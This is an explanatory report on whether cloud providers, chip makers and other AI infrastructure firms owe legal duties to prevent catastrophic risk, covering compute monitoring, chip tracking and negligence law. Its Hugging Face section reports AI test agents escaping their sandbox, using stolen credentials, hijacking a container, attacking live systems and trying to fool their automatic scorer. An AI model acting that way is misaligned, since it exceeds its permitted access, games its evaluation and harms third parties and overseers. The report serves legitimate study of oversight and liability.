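# Legal duties of cloud providers, chip suppliers and other AI infrastructure companies to assess and prevent catastrophic risk

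## Who controls the infrastructure behind advanced AI, and what would a legal duty require?

AI infrastructure companies design and make chips, build servers, run data centres and rent out computing power, or "compute". AI developers, the companies that train AI models, depend on them because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether infrastructure companies have a legal duty to guard against catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of essential services. No single body of law settles the question. Those that might apply include negligence, product liability, export control, cybersecurity law, the rules for hazardous industries and the duties of company directors, and they vary by country.

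### From chipmaking machines to users

The most advanced chip factories print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Foundries, the largest of which is TSMC of Taiwan, use these machines to make chips that other companies design. Nvidia designs most AI chips, with AMD and Google well behind. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts ASML's share of these machines at 100%, TSMC's share of advanced chips at about 90% and Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95%. The works it cites for this concentration date from 2021 and 2022, so the figures are a rough guide and may not match today's market.

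TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chip manufacturing (foundry) market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) put its share at 73%, with Samsung second and China's SMIC third. Both figures include chips for phones and cars as well as AI chips, which probably explains why they are below 90%.

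Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with memory and networking equipment, and data centre operators supply the building, electricity and cooling. Cloud providers rent out this computing capacity by the hour, from data centres they own or space they lease. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they held 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba next at 4% each, followed by SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI) at 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave at 2% each. Only about a third of this market is AI work, so these are not shares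 of AI compute.

The chain ends with the AI developer, which trains a model on this equipment, and the user of that model.

The supply chain becomes less concentrated from chipmaking equipment to cloud services, which matters for any duty to refuse business. If ASML turns away a chipmaker, it cannot buy the same machine elsewhere, but a cloud customer refused by Amazon can try Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave.

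Several companies also operate in more than one layer. Google rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications built on them. It also designs AI chips and now sells them to other data centre operators; IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports supply deals through Oracle and Crux AI. Anthropic and SpaceX, which both train AI models, now count as infrastructure companies too. They entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, as Haranas (2026) noted in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. A duty on "cloud providers" or "AI developers" therefore attaches to an activity, and one company may owe both duties. The duty must also cover companies that supply their own computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its computer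 use as internal.

### Three obligations and two kinds of risk

People who say that infrastructure companies should "take responsibility" for catastrophic risk may have any of three obligations in mind.

- **Assessing risk** means finding out how the company's products or services could contribute to a catastrophe, and how likely that is.
- **Taking safeguards** means acting on the answer: securing the machines, limiting what they can do, cutting off a dangerous workload.
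- **Accounting for suppliers and customers** means knowing where components come from, who is buying, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the product. The customer half of this is the customer check, which banks call "know your customer".

A law can impose one of these duties without the others. For example, a cloud provider could verify every customer's identity without assessing what harm their work might do, or write a careful risk assessment without changing its practices.

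Heim and colleagues argue that the law should give compute providers four roles: securing infrastructure, keeping records of its use, verifying customers and their activities, and restricting access for those who break the rules. They point to industries where such obligations already exist. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and in some cases refuse boarding. Banks must do much the same to stop money laundering. Compute providers already have duties concerning child sexual abuse material, personal data and terrorist content. How far these duties could extend to dangerous AI work depends partly on how much of its customers' activity a provider can observe.

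The obligations also depend on the kind of risk. Risk to the service is the chance that the infrastructure fails or that someone breaks into it. Heim and colleagues give the example of an attack on a widely used AI model that shuts down dozens of critical services across a country. Risk from use is the chance that a customer, or an AI system the customer runs, uses the infrastructure to harm other people, which can happen even when the provider's equipment is working perfectly. For this risk, Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm.

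Service failure and customer misuse raise very different legal problems. When the service fails, the provider controlled what went wrong and has contracts with many of the people who lose out. When a customer misuses the service, someone else did the harmful act, and the victim often has no relationship with the provider. Locks, backups and patches help protect the service, but addressing misuse requires some knowledge of the customer, and perhaps of the customer's work.

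### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a model that takes many actions on its own, such as running commands or opening web pages. OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it ran the tests in an environment that it intended to seal off from the internet.

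The agents got out through Artifactory, JFrog's tool for storing software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

The attack began in OpenAI's research environment. During the attack, the agents took over a container (an isolated software environment) that belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. They also stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account at a service that OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1".

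OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with the tests the agents were taking. The agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, in what OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events.

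Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its monitoring software. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, that it had told law enforcement and that it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems set off an investigation, and on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

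OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy offline, made fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

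Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their study is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't verify OpenAI's handling of the affair, because OpenAI's investigation and the claims in its report were outside the study's scope. OpenAI is the only source for the dates on which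 it noticed what was happening.

This incident involved both kinds of risk. Hugging Face's service was itself compromised, but Modal's was not. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief telling Reuters that a customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's platform and isolation were never compromised. OpenAI's account is consistent with this.

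The Modal episode is evidence against relying heavily on customer checks. The customer was running a security benchmark, and verifying its identity would have revealed nothing alarming. The agents that misused the container were not customers at all. A safeguard such as refusing to let customers leave code-running services open to anyone on the internet might have prevented the misuse.

### Where a legal duty comes from

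A company can come under a duty in several ways, and the way determines who can hold it to account.

| Source | How the duty arises | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature passes a law | Prosecutors or regulators; victims too, if the statute lets them sue |
| Regulation | A public agency writes detailed rules under powers that a statute gives it | The agency, through fines, orders or refused licences |
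| Court-made liability | Judges develop rules as they decide lawsuits | The injured person, by suing for compensation |
| Contract | The company agrees to terms with a customer or supplier | The other party to the contract |
| Voluntary commitment | The company announces a policy or makes a promise | Usually nobody, though a regulator may step in if the promise misled consumers |

(The word "regulation" has a second meaning in the European Union, where it is also the name for a type of legislation that binds directly in every member state.)

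Most of these rows are relevant to the Hugging Face incident. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main United States law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its author's control. That author was convicted, but he had released his program on purpose. The Act's central offences require intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI says it never intended its agents to leave the test environment. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

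Under court-made liability rules, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without relying on a prosecutor. It would argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and a court would apply the tests for when one party must protect another. The warnings of May, June and early July would be important in such a case. Contract law would protect fewer people. As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI was bound by its terms, but a stranger harmed by the same agents would have had no contract to rely on. OpenAI has also published a plan to harden its research systems and monitor its models more closely. On its own, that plan is a voluntary commitment, and Hugging Face could not sue merely because OpenAI fell behind on it.

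### What counts as existing law

Claims that "existing law" already obliges infrastructure companies to prevent catastrophe can mean three things, of very different strength.

The strongest source of legal duty is law in force, meaning the statutes and regulations that bind companies today. Many measures in this field have been repealed or only proposed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies with large computing clusters to report them to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers and their clients to report on the development of the most advanced models, but the proposal is not binding.

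Settled doctrine consists of court-made rules that judges routinely apply. Under these rules, a person who carelessly causes injury must usually pay compensation. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, the person must pay even if they were careful, a rule known as strict liability. Even when the doctrine is settled, its result for a cloud provider can be uncertain, because judges must still decide how it applies to new facts.

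Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the law should treat advanced AI like dynamite, a contested extension of settled doctrine that courts have not yet adopted. The company hosting a model and the user running it might then each be liable for all of the harm, however careful they had been. Porcaro admits that the argument is no "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally kept this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and a data breach usually causes neither. A victim could still make the argument in court without new legislation, though the judge would be free to reject it.

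## What can chip makers and cloud providers see and stop?

Whether a company has a legal duty to prevent harm often depends on what it knew or could have found out, and on what it could have done. Cloud providers and chip makers differ on both counts. A cloud provider keeps its machines and rents out time on them, so it can monitor how customers use them and stop them. A chip maker can usually see little of how its chips are used after it sells them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can cut off cloud access at any time, but nobody can take back a chip after export.

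### Four roles for cloud providers

Providers already partly fill the four roles that Heim and colleagues want the law to give them. As a securer, a provider protects its buildings, hardware and network, while customers protect their own data, passwords and software. When a Modal customer's open access point let in OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the mistake was in the customer's share of this work. Heim and colleagues think the usual protections stop most opportunistic attackers if customers do their part, but are almost certainly too weak against state-backed hackers.

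A record keeper stores information about who used the machines and how much, so that investigators can later connect an incident to a person or company. A verifier checks that information. For instance, if a customer says it is training several small models, the provider might test whether it is training one large one instead. An enforcer restricts or ends access. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification because a provider may need to act on information it did not gather itself, such as intelligence from the police.

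### What a provider learns from ordinary business

Providers collect a lot of information to bill customers, catch fraud and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | What a provider can infer | Can the customer falsify it? |
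|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | How much computing the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and on what kind of job | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are (only some providers collect this) | The kind of job, in more detail | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
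| Code, data and model settings | What the customer is actually doing | Providers do not normally see it |

Chip-hours are the most useful of these for finding large AI developers. To estimate how many operations a customer has run, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use and the share of top speed that they typically reach. President Biden's revoked order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need to run about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 34% of top speed for 90 days to reach it. Few customers rent chips on that scale, so a provider could question those few closely and ignore the rest.

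The total does not show what the customer did with the chips. The customer might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or run a finished model for millions of users (inference). But large training runs have recognisable features. Tens of thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rejects arithmetic precision as a test for telling training from inference. Some people expect training to need more precise arithmetic, but developers have also trained large models at low precision.

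### How accurately can anyone recognise training?

Several research teams have tried to identify AI training from physical measurements, without seeing a customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Some runs trained AI models, some used finished models and some did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency.

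In the baseline test, the classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the runs held back for testing. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

At that false-alarm rate, a provider that tested 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would wrongly flag about 300. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about classifiers in earlier studies, which were roughly 95% accurate, because a false report to a regulator could have serious consequences. They suggest that providers concentrate on customers with very large clusters, ask what those customers are doing and investigate when the classifier is unsure. Rahman and Tajdari's machines had at most eight data centre chips each, so their result may not hold for a cluster of 60,000 chips.

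Their method also relies on readings that pass through software on the monitored machine. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can usually trust these readings because it controls the underlying system, but a regulator monitoring a company that owns its computers has less reason to trust them. Two other teams have tried measuring power from outside.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not been trained on.

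Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to detect large training runs using a single power meter for a whole facility. During such a run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If run continuously, it would raise about three false alarms a day at a site doing no large-scale training, though combining a day's readings can reduce that number.

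This evidence is weaker than that from the other two tests because the power data were simulated. The meter detects the rhythm of power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

Measurements from working data centres support the basic idea. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, because so many chips drew peak power at the same moment, while inference left about 21%.

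In all three classification studies, training was harder to detect when the operator disguised it. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training a model, which is ordinary and lawful. The provider would still not know whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What stays hidden

To learn that, a provider would have to examine the customer's code, data or model. Providers' terms generally rule this out unless the customer agrees, the provider must do it to keep the system working, or the law requires it. Routine inspection would also raise serious privacy concerns. But when a provider runs a ready-made model for its customers, their requests pass through software the provider operates. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their proposals.

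Encryption can hide even more. Customers have long been able to encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt the data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel data centre processors have one, and cloud providers including Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines with this feature. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long.

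The same technology could give providers and regulators information that they cannot get today. The sealed part of the chip can sign a statement about the work it has done, a process called attestation. A customer could then prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes similarly protected meters inside the chip that would count its activity. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that techniques for proving what a customer had done were not yet fully validated in commercial use.

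### What a chip maker knows after the sale

A chip maker has records of its direct customers, but it may know little about who buys from them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS into how restricted Nvidia chips reached China. The routes included shell companies, purchases through research initiatives and shipments through Southeast Asian countries.

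C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States and Singapore are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and counted every chip.

Nvidia's main tool for monitoring chips after sale is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program that sends data from its chips, such as power use and temperature, to a service run by Nvidia. According to Converge Digest, the system can also check that a chip is running approved firmware, the basic software built into the device.

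Nvidia's location technology estimates where a chip is from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because network congestion also causes delays. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* says the method is unlikely to show more than which country a chip is in.

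A location check is of little use if someone can pass off one chip as another. Nvidia therefore builds a digital certificate into each data centre chip and uses it to sign the readings, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the full cryptographic check on a chip's identity and configuration works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The full check doesn't cover the older H100 and H200, both of which smugglers have moved to China.

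The system was largely voluntary at first, but Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

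Nvidia says the system already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is less than twice the number Heim and colleagues estimated for a single very large training run. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it would verify location during audits. Nvidia also disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

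TRT World's account of the location check gives no error rate, so it is hard to judge how much smuggling the check would catch. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the voluntary version was unlikely to do much because operators could decline to install it. The new rule gives Nvidia more leverage over companies that want to keep buying from it, but a buyer of smuggled chips has no reason to sign up. Some lawmakers have proposed making location checks compulsory.

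### Why Nvidia will not build an off switch

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid concerns about backdoors. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position on backdoors when Chinese authorities were questioning Nvidia about its H20 chip. PC Gamer quotes him as writing that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that need eliminating.

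Anyone who stole the means of using a remote off switch could shut down data centres, even if customers knew about the switch and had agreed to it. But a switch they had agreed to would not be a secret backdoor, so Reber's argument is strongest against hidden switches.

Software updates offer a chip maker a weaker form of control. Owners want new drivers and security fixes, and the maker could withhold them from a customer that broke its rules. The chip would keep running but become less secure. Rahman and Tajdari mention a stronger proposal, by the researcher James Petrie, to build licences into a chip's firmware to help enforce export controls.

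### Ways of stopping a customer

A cloud provider's power to stop a customer starts with its contract. Terms of service can forbid dangerous uses and allow the provider to respond by slowing or stopping a job, reducing the number of chips available or closing the account. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers withhold the computing power needed for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained any necessary approval.

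A provider can easily close an account because it controls the hardware, but stopping one particular model is much harder. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged this impossible unless the provider could look at the customer's code or data.

Other companies in the supply chain have blunter options. Tom's Hardware reports that in April the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia terminated the company's contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity.

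A chip maker can refuse further sales, withdraw partner status or attach conditions to supply. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says, without naming a source, that Nvidia has limited the share of chips that cloud companies may rent out for Chinese AI development. If a chip maker refuses further sales, the chips a customer already has will keep working.

Infrastructure companies can also help after an attack has begun by isolating machines, preserving records and tracing activity to an account. But tracing may not identify the attacker. At Modal, the account belonged to a customer whose container OpenAI's agents had taken over.

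### Where these powers run out

These checks work best when an AI developer rents a large amount of computing power from one independent provider. A developer with its own data centre has no outside company to check its work, and a company that checks itself or a close business partner has a reason to report falsely. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny and a scheme to protect whistleblowers.

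A customer can also spread its work across several providers, each of which sees only part of it. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that cloud customers who seem unrelated may be working together. Providers could look for this by sharing information and by recording both how fast each customer uses computing power and how much it uses in total. They would also need to classify jobs reliably, so the error rates matter here too.

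The hardest cases are harmful uses that need little computing power. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a small job is easy to miss among thousands of others. A system designed to find large training runs would probably not have flagged the container at Modal.

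## When does negligence law require a company to guard against harm done by others?

Negligence is court-made law on careless harm. It is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and applies to new technologies without new legislation. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not they have a contract with them. Each US state has its own version of these rules.

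Suppose a cloud provider rents chips to a customer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment. Patients die, and their families sue the provider. They would have to prove four things: that the provider owed the patients a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have (breach), that this failure led to the deaths (causation), and that the law compensates this kind of harm (damage). The deaths would satisfy the last requirement, but the provider could contest the other three. Duty would be the hardest to prove because someone else's system caused the harm.

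### The general rule and its exceptions

A person who could easily stop a stranger's crime usually has no legal duty to try. The same rule applies to companies, but courts make exceptions.

One exception applies when a company has a special relationship with the victim. A hotel must take reasonable steps to protect its guests from intruders, because they depend on it for their safety. The relationship can also be with the wrongdoer. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens.

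The cloud provider has a relationship with its customer but not with the hospital's patients. Courts have mostly kept this exception for people such as parents, jailers and therapists, who have authority over the wrongdoer or professional responsibility for them. A provider can shut down a customer's machines at any time, so it has more control over the customer than a seller has over a buyer. Even so, treating the provider as the customer's guardian would greatly extend the exception.

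Negligent entrustment covers people who hand something dangerous to someone unfit to use it, such as a car owner who lends the car to a drunk friend. The victim must normally show that the owner knew, or had reason to know, that this particular person was likely to misuse it. A provider would be exposed to liability if it received a credible report that a customer was attacking hospitals and kept renting computing time to that customer, but probably not if it had heard nothing. This gives providers a reason not to investigate their customers closely. Courts developed the rule for physical objects, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover rented computing time.

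The broadest exception applies when a company's own conduct creates the risk. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a legal summary that American judges often follow, such a company ordinarily owes a duty of care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a company creates such a risk when it carelessly gives a criminal the means to do harm. He cites *United States v. Stevens*, a 2008 case about a newspaper photo editor who died after someone mailed anthrax to his office. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

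But judges have been much more protective of ordinary commerce. Car dealers, as Ramakrishnan notes, have no duty to find out whether their customers hold a driving licence, even though some will foreseeably drive badly. A judge can rule out a duty on policy grounds before a jury considers whether the company was careful. Ukrainian civilians who have sued American chip companies over parts found in Russian weapons have to overcome this reluctance to impose duties on sellers.

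Renting out general-purpose computing power looks more like selling cars than storing anthrax. The anthrax comparison is stronger when a provider stores the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan applies the anthrax case to AI developers that store weights carelessly. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider if someone stole the weights by getting past security that the provider was responsible for.

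Data-breach lawsuits are another precedent for making a company guard against criminals. According to the policy group Fathom, companies that hold sensitive data must take reasonable care to protect it, and victims have sued over missing firewalls, weak encryption and known flaws companies ignored. But these cases mainly protect people whose data the company holds, and the hospital's patients may never have given the cloud provider any data.

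### When a failure harms a whole city

Courts have sometimes declined to impose a duty because too many people could sue. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the hydrants did not have enough pressure, and the fire spread to Moch's warehouse. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that the company owed Moch no duty. He reasoned that the company had failed to provide a benefit rather than launched a force that does harm. He also warned that a contrary ruling would make suppliers to a city owe duties to an indefinite number of people.

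The same court went further in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). Julius Strauss fell on the unlit basement stairs of his apartment building during a 1977 power failure that left most of New York City dark. He bought electricity for his own apartment from Con Edison, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The court held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, in order to keep the company's liability manageable. A jury in an earlier case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent over the blackout. Two judges dissented, objecting that the company had not shown that liability would be ruinous.

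Cloud outages could raise the same problem. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* mentions a 15-hour failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025. If a similar outage stopped a hospital from treating patients, those patients would be in much the same position as Strauss, injured by the loss of a service that someone else had bought.

Cardozo's distinction is less helpful to a provider whose machines carry out an attack, since those machines are doing harm rather than failing to do good. But van der Merwe and colleagues say judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair or socially undesirable. A provider could therefore have a better argument against owing any duty after ten thousand deaths than after one. *Moch* and *Strauss* bind only New York courts, though, and neither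 involved a company whose equipment a criminal had used as a weapon.

### How much care is reasonable?

If a duty exists, the next issue is whether the company breached it. Judge Learned Hand set out a famous test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

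*B* < *P* × *L*.

When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose a customer check costs a cloud provider $2 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe.

| Yearly chance without the check | Loss counted | Yearly benefit of the check | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $50,000 | $2 million |
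| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion, the most the company can pay | $500,000 | $2 million |

In the first row, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and halving it saves $5 million. Skipping the check is negligent, even though there is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen in any given year. So the law can require a precaution against a catastrophe even when it is unlikely.

In the second row, the disaster is a hundred times less likely, and the check is worth only $50,000 a year. A provider that skipped it would not be negligent, even if the $10 billion disaster happened. Skipping the check becomes negligent when the yearly chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 2,500, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

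Uncertainty can also count against the provider. If the first two estimates seem equally likely to be right, the average benefit is about $2.5 million, which still exceeds the check's cost. The check is worth buying as long as the higher estimate has at least about a 40% chance of being right.

In the last row, the company can lose only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss. A court would still count the whole loss, so skipping the check would still be negligent. But halving the chance of losing $1 billion is worth only $500,000 a year to the company, so it will skip the check if it cares only about money.

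Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm whether or not it ran the check, so the check would only cut its expected bill from $1 million a year to $500,000. Under negligence, a company that ran the check would have taken reasonable care and should owe nothing, so the check would save it the full $1 million.

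In this example, that is still not enough to justify spending $2 million. The company would need $2 billion in assets for the check to be worth its cost under negligence, and $4 billion under strict liability. Amazon or Microsoft could pay a $10 billion judgment, but many specialist cloud companies could not, and none of them could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

The prospect of bankruptcy can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes an AI developer that has caused a disaster and expects to lose the lawsuits. Because it has little left to lose, it may try a risky new project that could earn enough to save it.

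Juries do not usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Fathom lists the same considerations Hand used: how likely the harm was, how severe it was and how burdensome the precautions would have been. It also points out that non-experts may have to judge, years later, which safety measures were reasonable in a field that has since changed completely.

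### Do voluntary standards count?

Published safety standards can make it easier for a jury to decide whether a company was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) claims that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that companies prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading AI developers do not appear to have such a plan, so the paper concludes that these developers are already breaching a duty of care.

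In support, they cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case also decided by Learned Hand. The tugs had no working radio receivers, missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that this was no excuse, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-related industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A cloud provider that ignored a widely used security standard would have to justify that choice. Voluntary pledges, such as the accord that Nvidia and five other technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, might also help a jury decide what precautions were feasible.

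Failing to follow a published recommendation may be evidence of breach, but that does not make the recommendation legally binding. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent even if it followed industry custom, but the case does not require companies to adopt every recommendation. NIST says that companies may apply its framework as best suits their needs, so a company could argue that leaving out one suggestion was consistent with the framework. And if most developers have no plan for halting a dangerous system, a plaintiff cannot call such plans industry custom and would have to show that having one was reasonable in its own right.

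A company without a plan is also not liable in negligence until its failure injures someone to whom it owed a duty. The argument is even weaker for infrastructure companies. Kierans and colleagues mention compute providers among those who might share liability for a dangerous model, but the recommendation they rely on is about developing and deploying AI systems, and a company that rents out chips may do neither.

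### Would the precaution have made a difference?

The families in the hospital case must also show that the provider's carelessness caused the deaths, meaning that the attack would probably have failed, or never happened, if the provider had taken the missing precaution. Showing that the attack ran on the provider's machines isn't enough.

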